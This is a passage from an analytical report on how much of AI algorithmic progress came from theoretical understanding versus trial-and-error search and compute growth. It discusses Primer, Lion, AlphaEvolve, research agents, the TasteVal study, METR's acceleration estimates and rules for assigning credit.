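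Primer is better evidence for search. David So and colleagues evolved small language models and found two changes that explained most of the gain. One was to square the output of ReLU, so that 3 becomes 9 and negative inputs still give 0. The other was to add a convolution three tokens wide after the queries, keys and values. The saving largely held at 1.9 billion parameters, where Primer matched a transformer on language tasks with a third of the compute. However, the 4× saving is relative to the original T5 design, and gated activations could also have produced some of it.

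Primer's convolution resembles the short filter that Mamba needs for recall. An evolutionary search found Primer's convolution before Olsson and colleagues explained why such a filter helps, while the H3 team arrived at a similar filter by diagnosing what earlier models lacked. Whether search or understanding gets credit for a mechanism can therefore depend on which line of work a developer followed.

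Lion updates each weight as follows:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

weight ← weight − η × (sign(c) + λ × weight)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The symbols are the same as for Adam, with λ added for the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two. In this much more open space, the best of two million programs found by random search was clearly worse than AdamW. Evolutionary search succeeded by starting from AdamW, and Xiangning Chen and colleagues then removed redundant steps from the resulting program by hand. Lion's update is similar to those of RPROP and other older sign-based methods.

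Lion's large savings on images did not carry over to language models. Wen and colleagues tuned Lion carefully and found that it performed about as well as AdamW, so its compute-equivalent gain on language models is close to 1. Most developers kept AdamW or later switched to Muon.

### Language models as the source of changes

Most random mutations produce code that fails or makes no sense. A language model can propose changes that a programmer might make. Google DeepMind used this approach in AlphaEvolve (2025). A person marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies an automatic test that scores each version. Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and write new ones, and the system keeps a varied set of good programs to build on.

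AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a matrix multiplication into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The number of arithmetic operations stayed the same, so the compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP is exactly 1, meaning no improvement. Measured in time, the gain is a factor of 1.01, which would contribute about 0.1% of the log total if it were included in the 3,360× reconstruction.

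### Agents that edit training code

Other systems give the program more freedom to change the model itself. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues introduced ASI-Arch, in which language models propose, code and test new versions of linear attention. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training script of a small model, trains it for a few minutes and keeps the edit if the loss falls. *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* describes a similar agent that tried to improve a model by training it on preferences between pairs of outputs.

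| System | Experiments | Kept | Result | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 106 | Better scores than human-designed linear attention | Tested only up to about 400 million parameters |
| Karpathy's agent on nanochat | About 700 | About 20 | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | Gains held from 12 layers to 24 |
| Preference-training agent | 50, of which 45 gave valid output | 2 | Both scored below the model before training | No gain to test |

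Karpathy's result is the most useful of these for measuring progress because he combined the changes and tested them on the deeper model. Training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a factor of 1.12. Many of the edits adjusted settings such as weight decay and the starting weights. One edit added a multiplier that the attention scores had lacked. Karpathy had missed this fault, which left attention spread too thinly. The agent found the fix by trying it, and the diagnosis came afterward.

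Liu and colleagues also had a language model trace where ASI-Arch's design ideas came from. The model attributed slightly under half of the components in the 106 successful designs to human papers and about 45% to analysis of the system's own earlier experiments, and it classed about 7% as original. The labels are uncertain, but they suggest that even a search with little supervision relied mostly on existing knowledge and feedback from its own results.

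The preference-training agent did improve its model after a researcher rewrote its instructions. This is one small case, and the score the agent was optimising was an imperfect measure of human preferences.

Noise is a problem for any system that keeps whatever scores best. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the luckiest result will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Agents ran into this problem in the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated runs of their final code showed none. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements. Humans cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% they cut from the time, and the agents were better value only up to about $3,000 of spending. Agents have since beaten the human record in the optimizer version of the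 contest.

### Choosing better experiments

An agent can find improvements faster by running more experiments or by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the choice of experiments separately. It used eight new research tasks, including selecting training data and training language models. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computation on one chip.

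They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, if an expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score, the model would need about 17. Each attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for a human.

This 2.3× cannot go into the formula for the share of understanding, because it measures the compute saved in finding improvements, not in training the finished model. It also concerns speed more than quality. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

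Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions from the models by how new their ideas were. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a structural component not found in the literature. None of the 540 was classified as invented, and a check of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs found no invented ones either.

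The human submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. This weakens what sounds like a strong case for search. Novelty is also a poor test of understanding. Using muP to set a learning rate means following a known recipe, even though the recipe came from a derivation, and a random change could produce a new component.

A better test is whether a model can predict the result of an experiment before it runs. The researchers asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same runs. Repeating the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring limited the lowest achievable error to about 0.211. The best models closed roughly half of that gap. They could therefore partly predict which changes would work, but accurate prediction does not require knowing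 why a change works, as scaling laws show.

Some of the models' working habits look less like understanding. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure random variation, but the strongest human participants did so at the start and then ignored differences smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

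More reasoning between experiments seemed to help. When Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while it waited for results, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, again with a wide margin of error. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. The advantage over experts is probably best described as well-informed search with some predictive knowledge behind it. The study did not record whether a diagnosis had pointed to each successful change, and a claim of understanding would require that evidence.

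All of this work started from a given research problem. Models are still worse than people at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with research published the following year. It reports that the agents matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Such judgement is hard to score because people disagree about it too. Anthropic used the preferences of experienced researchers to build a benchmark of 92 comparisons between AI safety proposals, and estimated that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with experts is a weaker test than the results of the research, since the experts may be wrong.

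### Faster research inside the laboratories

Companies now use agents for much of this work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but available compute had also grown. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

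OpenAI published a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These figures suggest that agents do more to reduce the effort of each trial than to supply the reason for it.

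The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

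In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check which discoveries produced the gain.

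Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Besides training compute, a laboratory spends compute on experiments, and a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it. He uses a model in which

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much effective labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the speed-up on a log scale. Tadepalli argues that after allowing for such growth, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

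He assumes that software progress "comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work". His equation treats derived ideas and guesses the same, since both need labour to produce and compute to test. But if a large part of the acceleration came from running more experiments, theory would keep its share of the gains only if it considerably improved the choice of experiments.

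## What gains that appear only at scale imply about discovery

More compute allows more experiments, but it can also make an existing method more valuable. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new architecture in 2018, when it trains models with 10²⁰ FLOP and the new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10. Suppose also that this gain doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. Over the next six years, the laboratory changes only the size of its training runs, which grow tenfold every two years. By 2024 it trains with 10²³ FLOP, and the gain over the old design has reached 80×.

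Measured against the old design, efficiency appears to have grown by 41% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the original 10× makes up 53% of the gain and the later 8× makes up 47%. Both the inventors and the people who made and bought the chips can claim the 8×, because it would not exist without the new design, and the design alone would have stayed at 10×. Any way of dividing the credit between them is therefore a convention.

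Compute is therefore a third candidate for credit, alongside understanding and trial and error. If we credit the 8× gain to compute, we can't also credit it to whichever of the other two produced the architecture.

Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance of frontier models to compute, but nearly all the models in their data are transformers. If transformers benefit more from extra compute than older networks did, the study's method counts that additional benefit as an effect of compute rather than the architecture.

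### The same methods with compute held fixed

Forethought compares the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 under two assumptions about compute. If compute grows as it did historically, the gain is about 21,400×. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is about 155×, and the time for efficiency to double rises from about 7 months to 13. On a logarithmic scale, 51% of the gain remains at fixed compute, so up to 49% could be due to growth in compute. Nearly all of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

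Both of these figures are probably too high, because they are based on the earlier version of the decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues, which gave 6,930× for 2023 instead of the revised 3,360×. In the revised version, they estimate that progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as low as 20×, which is 37% of the 3,360× on a logarithmic scale and less than the 32× they expect from Moore's law over ten years. The share of progress attributed to compute therefore depends on the level at which compute is held fixed, and no level is obviously correct.

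### Tests on two small models

Sanderson and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classes the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent innovations, a type that may do harm at low compute. From published results, it estimates gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture of experts, compared with about 1.7× for layer normalization, which it classes as compute-independent.

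In tests on small GPT-style models, each variant was trained for 50,000 steps and judged by how much sooner or later it reached the baseline's loss.

| Change | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
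| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent changes did better in the larger model, as expected, but by the reported figures neither beat the baseline. Those figures look doubtful, because both variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline at the larger size, which under the team's own definition means a gain of at least 1. The compute-independent gains shrank a good deal, so they seem to depend on scale too, but in the opposite direction.

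Two sizes that differ by a factor of about two can't establish a trend. The experiment also left out the two cases that matter most, mixture of experts and the comparison between transformers and LSTMs. The evidence for scale-dependent gains still comes mainly from the LSTM experiment and the Chinchilla calculation.

### How much compute the discoveries took

A method that helps only at scale can take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training. For each one, he added up the compute used in every experiment in the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

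About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run.

Barnett counts each innovation once, regardless of the size of its gain, and suggests that later work should relate development costs to gains. The figures from the reconstruction allow a rough attempt at this.

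| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 352× |
| Rotary encoding | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44× |
| RMS normalization | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17× |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7× |

The first and last gains are for 2023 compute budgets and the others come from very small models, but the differences are large enough that the comparison still holds. The transformer was the most valuable innovation and took the least compute. Its team used one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. A cap on compute at GPT-2's level would have ruled out the Chinchilla experiments but not the transformer.

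Barnett includes only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts and the earlier research that each paper built on. But researchers often use more compute than they need. Porian and colleagues later recovered the Chinchilla rule with about 1/300 of the compute listed in the table. The compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, but it also rose with the hardware researchers had, so the growth may only mean that they had more compute available.

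Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Forethought argues that capping the size of training runs would work better than people assume, because many of the gains would never appear. These conclusions are compatible, because under a strict cap someone could still have invented the transformer, even though nobody could have obtained the 352× gain.

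### A 1989 network with modern methods

Andrej Karpathy tried a more direct version of the fixed-compute comparison in 2022. He rebuilt a 1989 network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. Training originally took three days on a workstation, but about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images appear to be lost, so he used shrunken images from a later collection.

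His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test images. He then added later methods one after another. A modern loss function eliminated the errors on the training images but raised the test errors to 87. The AdamW optimizer reduced them to 72, training on slightly shifted copies of the images to 43, and dropout with ReLU activations to 32. Together these methods, from 33 years of research, removed about 60% of the errors but required nearly four times as much training. Training the original design on seven times as much data reduced its errors to 54, and combining the extra data with the newer methods reduced them to 24.

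After that he ran out of easy improvements. A tiny vision transformer did worse than the old design, and he noted that residual connections and normalization become useful only in much larger networks. He concluded that someone who went back to 1989 knowing all the later methods would soon have needed a more powerful computer.

In a later post he applied the same reasoning to AlexNet, whose design and training method he thought LeCun would have recognised in 1989. He was inclined to credit the "dark matter" of progress, his term for the work of the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and disks larger, wrote software for graphics processors, and built the services that helped researchers collect and label the training images.

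The rerun illustrates how little some later methods help a tiny network. But it covers only one task and measures errors instead of compute, so it can't be used to estimate the share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale.

### Do small experiments miss these gains?

If a method's advantage appears only in large runs, a researcher with a small budget will reject it, and whoever can afford to try many things at large scale will find it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and add that some methods may even worsen small models but improve large ones. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is one such method. The model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier.

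Small experiments would have revealed only one of the two largest known gains. Switching to the Chinchilla rule saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so researchers running a comparison at that size would have seen no reason to switch. But the transformer was already about eight times more efficient than the LSTM in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, a gap nobody would have overlooked. Speech may be different, since Sanderson and colleagues cite a study in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes.

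A small experiment can also measure how quickly a method improves with size, not only which method is ahead. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found regular scaling laws in models with 4 to 34 million parameters, which many researchers had thought too small to show them. The laws appeared only after extensive tuning. Trying 4 or 16 random combinations of settings per model size gave no usable law, 64 gave a visible but imprecise one, and 256 gave an accurate one.

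Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Many small experiments that seem to fail may therefore just be poorly tuned. The extra tuning is practical, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

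Lourie and colleagues are much less optimistic about extrapolating far beyond the data. They fitted the same law to several independent samples of runs and got widely varying estimates of the irreducible loss, which eventually dominates any long-range prediction. They also compared the two placements of normalization in a transformer and found that the newer one scaled better over the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that the older placement would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

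Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that LSTMs and transformers have the same irreducible loss. The assumption is reasonable because irreducible loss should depend on the text and not on the network, but small runs alone would hardly have established it.

Well-tuned runs at several small sizes can reveal that one method improves faster with scale than another, which weakens the case for large-scale search. They can't show how far ahead that method will be at a thousand times the compute. This is systematic measurement, but it works only for changes to the model. Lourie and colleagues warn that loss no longer reliably predicts ability once the training data change.

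### What a theory of exponents would be worth

Suppose two architectures perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but as compute grows, their losses fall with the exponents measured for the LSTM and the transformer, 0.067 and 0.093. If the weaker one is trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the other needs about 14 times less compute to reach the same loss. A theory that could predict both exponents from the designs would have identified the better architecture before any experiment showed a difference. That would have been more valuable than any other use of theory in this history, except perhaps the analysis behind the LSTM.

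According to Gundlach and colleagues, theorists have mostly treated the structure of the training data as the main influence on the scaling exponent. This view fits many results, including Gundlach and colleagues' own finding that plain gradient descent and AdamW have nearly the same exponent. But it gives no reason to expect the LSTM and the transformer to have different exponents. If better tuning made that difference disappear, the theorists would be right, and much of the gain attributable to compute would disappear too.

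Simple patterns don't explain which innovations depend on compute either. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that all their compute-dependent innovations affect attention, but said this might be a coincidence. The pattern fails for mixture of experts, one of their main examples, which usually replaces the feedforward networks and leaves attention unchanged.

Theory has sometimes helped to settle which design scales better. Lourie and colleagues say that the debate over where to put normalization lasted nearly three years and ended only when Xiong and colleagues published a theoretical analysis. An experiment by Lourie and colleagues favoured the same design and used about as much compute as five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, so careful measurement could probably have settled the debate too.

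### Whether scale makes discovery easy

Forethought argues that large budgets reduce the skill needed to recognise a good method. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a terrible version would then beat an LSTM by a huge margin. The reconstruction supports this argument, since at 2023 budgets an implementation that lost 90% of the transformer's advantage would still be 35 times more efficient than an LSTM. The tuning results also support it, because larger models work well with a wider range of settings.

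On this view, an inventor deserves credit mainly for saving time, because someone else would soon have found the same thing. The later success of xLSTM, a recurrent design that also scales well, suggests that more than one design could have produced similar gains at scale.

But a large advantage is easy to see only after somebody has built the method and tried it, which can take time. Developers had compute budgets at which the Kaplan rule's error was large, but they did not train the alternative until 2022. Testing at full scale also takes a lot of compute. One run at the 2023 budget uses over 300 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper combined.

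Scale therefore makes proposals easier to judge, so skill and theory become somewhat less valuable for choosing between them. They remain just as valuable for deciding what to build, because someone still has to come up with the proposals.

### Researchers found what they were looking for

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the dependence on compute with a deliberately extreme formula:

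capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 doesn't increase capability, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well increases capability to 10,000. If progress worked this way, a laboratory with fixed compute would soon stop benefiting from new ideas.

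Another possible explanation for the same history is that researchers developed methods for large runs because budgets were growing. If compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. If budgets had stopped growing, the same people might have kept finding better ways to use small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett expects something similar under strict caps.

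Cunningham and colleagues suggest this might be true but do not test it, though one of their results offers some support. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the 700× comes from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, while that switch accounts for nearly all of Forethought's 155×. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because training time also falls when engineers make better use of their chips. Still, matching GPT-2 became a popular challenge, and progress on that small, fixed target was fast.

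The same reply applies to Karpathy's rerun. Hardly anyone spent the years after 1989 improving digit readers with 10,000 parameters, so there is no particular reason to expect methods developed for much larger networks to suit one that small. The 155× figure has the same weakness, because it measures how much methods from an era of growing budgets help in small runs. That may be far less than researchers would have achieved if small runs were all they had.

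## Adding up the shares under different rules

Part of the gains may be due to compute, but people still had to propose each method, and most of them left some record of their reasons. The table compares the main cases. Percentages are log shares from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, and figures with a × are compute-equivalent gains, mostly from small models.

| Innovation | Prompt | How people chose the final form | When an explanation arrived | Weight |
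|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Derivation of vanishing gradients | Derivation for the core, argument for the gates | Before | 0%, as the baseline |
| Residual connections | Higher training error in deeper networks | Copying argument, then tests | Partly before | Part of the transformer's |
| Batch normalization | Theory of shifting inputs | Theory, then tests | Before, but wrong | None measured |
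| Transformer | Fixed-length list (for attention), slow sequential steps (for dropping recurrence) | Ablations | Partly before; steeper scaling still unexplained | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | New measurements of the Kaplan rule | Fitted trend | Two years after | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | Idle parameters need almost no compute | Experiments | Before, in outline | About 2× |
| Normalization inside the block | Deep transformers were hard to train | Tests | After, and disputed | 1.87× |
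| Rotary encoding | Requirement that only distance matter | Derivation | Before | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Gates in older networks | Comparison of eight designs | Six years after | 1.17× |
| muP | Theory of very wide networks | Derivation | Before | About 2× in one flawed comparison |
| Muon | Theory of matrix norms | Theory, then tuning in a contest | Before, but disputed | 1.1–2× |
| H3 | Failures on recall tasks | Design that supplied the missing abilities | Before | No saving over a transformer |
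| Filters for web text | Intuitions about good text | Benchmark scores | Mostly none | 12× for better data as a whole |

The advances most clearly derived from theory account for little of the measured progress. The LSTM contributes nothing because it is the baseline, and rotary encoding and muP save a factor of two at most. The transformer accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress, and it came from a thorough mix of understanding and trial and error, so any total depends mainly on how one judges it.

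These cases were also selected for their large gains or well-documented origins rather than at random, and both features could easily bias a count. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations would be a fairer sample, but someone would first have to research the motive behind each one.

### Four rules for giving credit

The share formula needs a number between 0 and 1 for the credit that understanding deserves in each case. There are at least four defensible rules for choosing it:

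1. **Stated motive.** Understanding gets credit if the inventors gave an analysis as their reason.
2. **Singled out.** It gets credit only if an earlier analysis pointed to this particular design.
3. **Correct.** The analysis must also have been right.
4. **Delay.** It gets credit only if the innovation would have come much later without the analysis.

The definition used so far, which requires an earlier analysis that pointed to the innovation, is the "singled out" rule. The table applies all four rules to seven cases. The entries are judgements, and those in the last column are little better than guesses.

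| Case | Stated motive | Singled out | Correct | Much later without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of the LSTM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Residual connections | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not |
| Batch normalization | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Transformer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably not |
| Chinchilla rule | Measurement | By a fitted trend | Right rule, wrong account of the old error | Probably not |
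| SwiGLU | No | No | No analysis to judge | Probably not |
| Muon | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Perhaps |

Batch normalization gets full credit under two rules and none under the third. Residual connections score well except under the delay rule (last column), where they lose credit because Highway Networks had already made very deep networks trainable seven months earlier. The transformer also gets little credit under the delay rule, because several groups were trying to eliminate sequential computation by 2017, and xLSTM later showed that a recurrent design can scale well too.

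The delay rule is hard to apply when more than one group does the same analysis. Hochreiter and Bengio's group both worked out why gradients vanish, so removing either analysis might have delayed the field very little, while removing both might have delayed it a lot. A fair version of the rule has to remove all analysis of a problem, and nobody knows what researchers would have done without it. The closest test is the short convolution, which Google's evolutionary search found for Primer a year before the H3 team reached a similar filter by diagnosis. Trial and error alone was enough in that case, but one case is weak evidence for a general claim.

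### From rules to percentages

The totals in the rest of this section are this report's own arithmetic on published gains. No study has published them as findings.

With weights of 72%, 16% and 12%, the formula becomes

share of understanding = 0.72 × u(transformer) + 0.16 × u(Chinchilla) + 0.12 × u(small changes)

where each u is the credit for understanding. The small changes, in which the reconstruction includes mixture of experts, have such varied origins that the table leaves their credit open. The low end of each range gives them nothing and the high end gives them everything.

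| Rule | Credit for the transformer | Total if Chinchilla counts as search | Total if Chinchilla counts as understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | 1 | 72–84% | 88–100% |
| Singled out | 1/2 | 36–48% | 52–64% |
| Correct | 3/8 | 27–39% | 43–55% |
| Delay | 0 | 0–12% | 16–28% |

If the transformer and the Chinchilla rule both came from trial and error, understanding accounts for at most 12% of the progress. If both came entirely from understanding, its share is at least 88%. If understanding gets half the credit for the transformer and full credit for the Chinchilla rule, its share is at least 52%.

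The transformer gets half credit because a diagnosis led to attention, while ablations showed how well attention worked without recurrence. The "correct" rule multiplies that half by three quarters, giving 3/8, because only about three quarters of the transformer's log gain was available at 2017 budgets and nobody had predicted the growth that followed.

If the small changes get half credit, understanding accounts for more than half of the total when the transformer's credit is above 0.61. That threshold drops to 0.39 if Chinchilla's scaling law counts as understanding. Many well-informed people would probably put the transformer's credit between those two numbers, and then whether understanding accounts for most of the progress depends on whether a scaling law counts as understanding.

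The 52% also depends on the choice of Chinchilla constants. The refitted constants give more weight to the transformer, and with them the same credits add up to at least 49%.

### If the transformer matters less

Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20% of their 22,000× gain, measured on a log scale, to the transformer. They also calculated that the Chinchilla rule saves a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of leading models, which is 7% to 14% of the gain. That leaves 66% to 73% without an identified source.

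| Credit | Assigned to understanding | Unassigned | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either | 0% | 66% | 0–66% |
| Half for the transformer, all for Chinchilla | 24% | 66% | 24–90% |
| All for both | 34% | 66% | 34–100% |

These ranges are too wide to be very useful. Adding the 2.6× for small changes from the other reconstruction would account for only 10 of the 66 percentage points from unidentified improvements. With these weights, how we classify the transformer's origin can change the total by at most 20 points, and the history of the unidentified improvements matters far more. Some of their share may come from the transformer's advantage growing with scale.

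### Adding better data

Neither set of weights so far has a separate row for better training data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another. The team that ran the comparison claimed a 10× gain for its own collection, DCLM-Baseline. That is close to the 12× that Patel and Han measured in much smaller runs.

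| | No data gain | 3× from data | 10× from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Chinchilla rule | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| Small changes | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Better data | 0% | 12% | 22% |

Most of the evidence on data filters suggests that they were found by trial and error. If none of the gain from better data is credited to understanding, and that gain was 10×, then understanding accounts for at most 78% of the total progress, even if every other gain is credited to it in full. Under the same rule, crediting understanding with half of the transformer's gain and all of Chinchilla's gives it a share of at least 41%, instead of 52%.

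The combined figures are rough because the transformer's gain is estimated from loss, the gain from data is estimated mainly from benchmark scores, and the calculation assumes that the two multiply. Still, leaving data out amounts to assuming that its gain is exactly 1, which is harder to defend than either 3 or 10.

### Why stated motives are weak evidence

The "stated motive" rule gives the highest totals, but it relies on what inventors wrote in papers that had to persuade reviewers. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes several habits that make such accounts unreliable.

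One of the trends that "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" criticizes is presenting speculation as explanation. Its main example is the theory that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift. The original paper never specified how to measure the shift, so nobody could say exactly what would refute the claim. A later paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. The dropout paper, by contrast, discusses a speculative connection with sexual reproduction at length, but in a section headed "Motivation", where no reader would mistake it for a result.

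Counting theorems in papers can also give theory too much credit, because a method's success may not depend on the mathematics published with it. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers. The Adam paper included a theorem about convex problems in support of the optimizer. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, but Adam kept working just as well.

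Researchers can also be mistaken about which change produced the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements in language modelling came from better tuning, not the new architectures. When they tuned all the models equally well, a plain LSTM performed best. If the architecture had little to do with the gain, even an honest account of why someone designed it doesn't explain the gain.

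Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately chose examples from researchers they admire, including several from their own papers, rather than surveying the field, so they can show that the problem exists but not how large it is. Most of the faults they describe make progress look more reasoned than it was, so the first row of the rules table should probably be treated as a ceiling. Papers can also make progress look less reasoned than it was. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence" for the success of gated activations, but someone with his experience may have had better reasons for his shortlist than he wrote down.

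The transformer illustrates the difficulty. The 2017 paper gave reasons for the design, and Llion Jones later recalled being surprised. Both accounts can be true, but the reasons suggest crediting understanding, while the surprise suggests crediting trial and error.

### Why there is no unique split

A better historical record would not settle how much understanding and search each contributed, because the two often work only in combination. Suppose a diagnosis alone would have produced a design that saves a factor of 4, trying variants without the diagnosis would have saved a factor of 2, and the two together save a factor of 64. In doublings, these gains are 2, 1 and 6.

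If the diagnosis comes first, it gets 2 of the 6 doublings, or 33%, and search gets 67%. If search comes first, it gets 1 doubling, or 17%, and the diagnosis gets 83%. If the gains simply multiplied, the total would have been 3 doublings, and taking logarithms would have given the same shares in either order. Here the order matters because 3 of the 6 doublings occur only when the diagnosis and search are both present.

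The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, averages each contribution over all possible orders. For two factors,

credit for A = ½ × [v(A) + v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the gain from whatever is in the brackets. The diagnosis gets ½ × (2 + 6 − 1) = 3.5 doublings, or 58%, and search gets 2.5, or 42%.

The same formula works when gains overlap. In Patel and Han's experiment, data's share was 52% or 92%, depending on which factor the overlap was subtracted from. Its share under the Shapley value is 72%, halfway between the two.

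Taking the average is a reasonable convention, but it gives strange results when each factor is useless alone. Two such factors get half each, no matter how long the diagnosis took. Adding compute as a third necessary factor would cut understanding's share from 50% to 33%, even though the history hasn't changed. Karpathy's post *nature of progress in deep learning* gives a reason to add it, since he thinks computing infrastructure and software have held back progress for decades.

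Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the predicted fall in perplexity from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, attributing about 19% to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. Their other estimates, a 22,000× gain from algorithms and a roughly millionfold increase in compute since 2014, give algorithms 42% on a log scale. The periods differ slightly, but the shares differ mostly because the second calculation divides the combined gain from algorithms and compute instead of the fall in perplexity, and uses logarithms instead of Shapley values.

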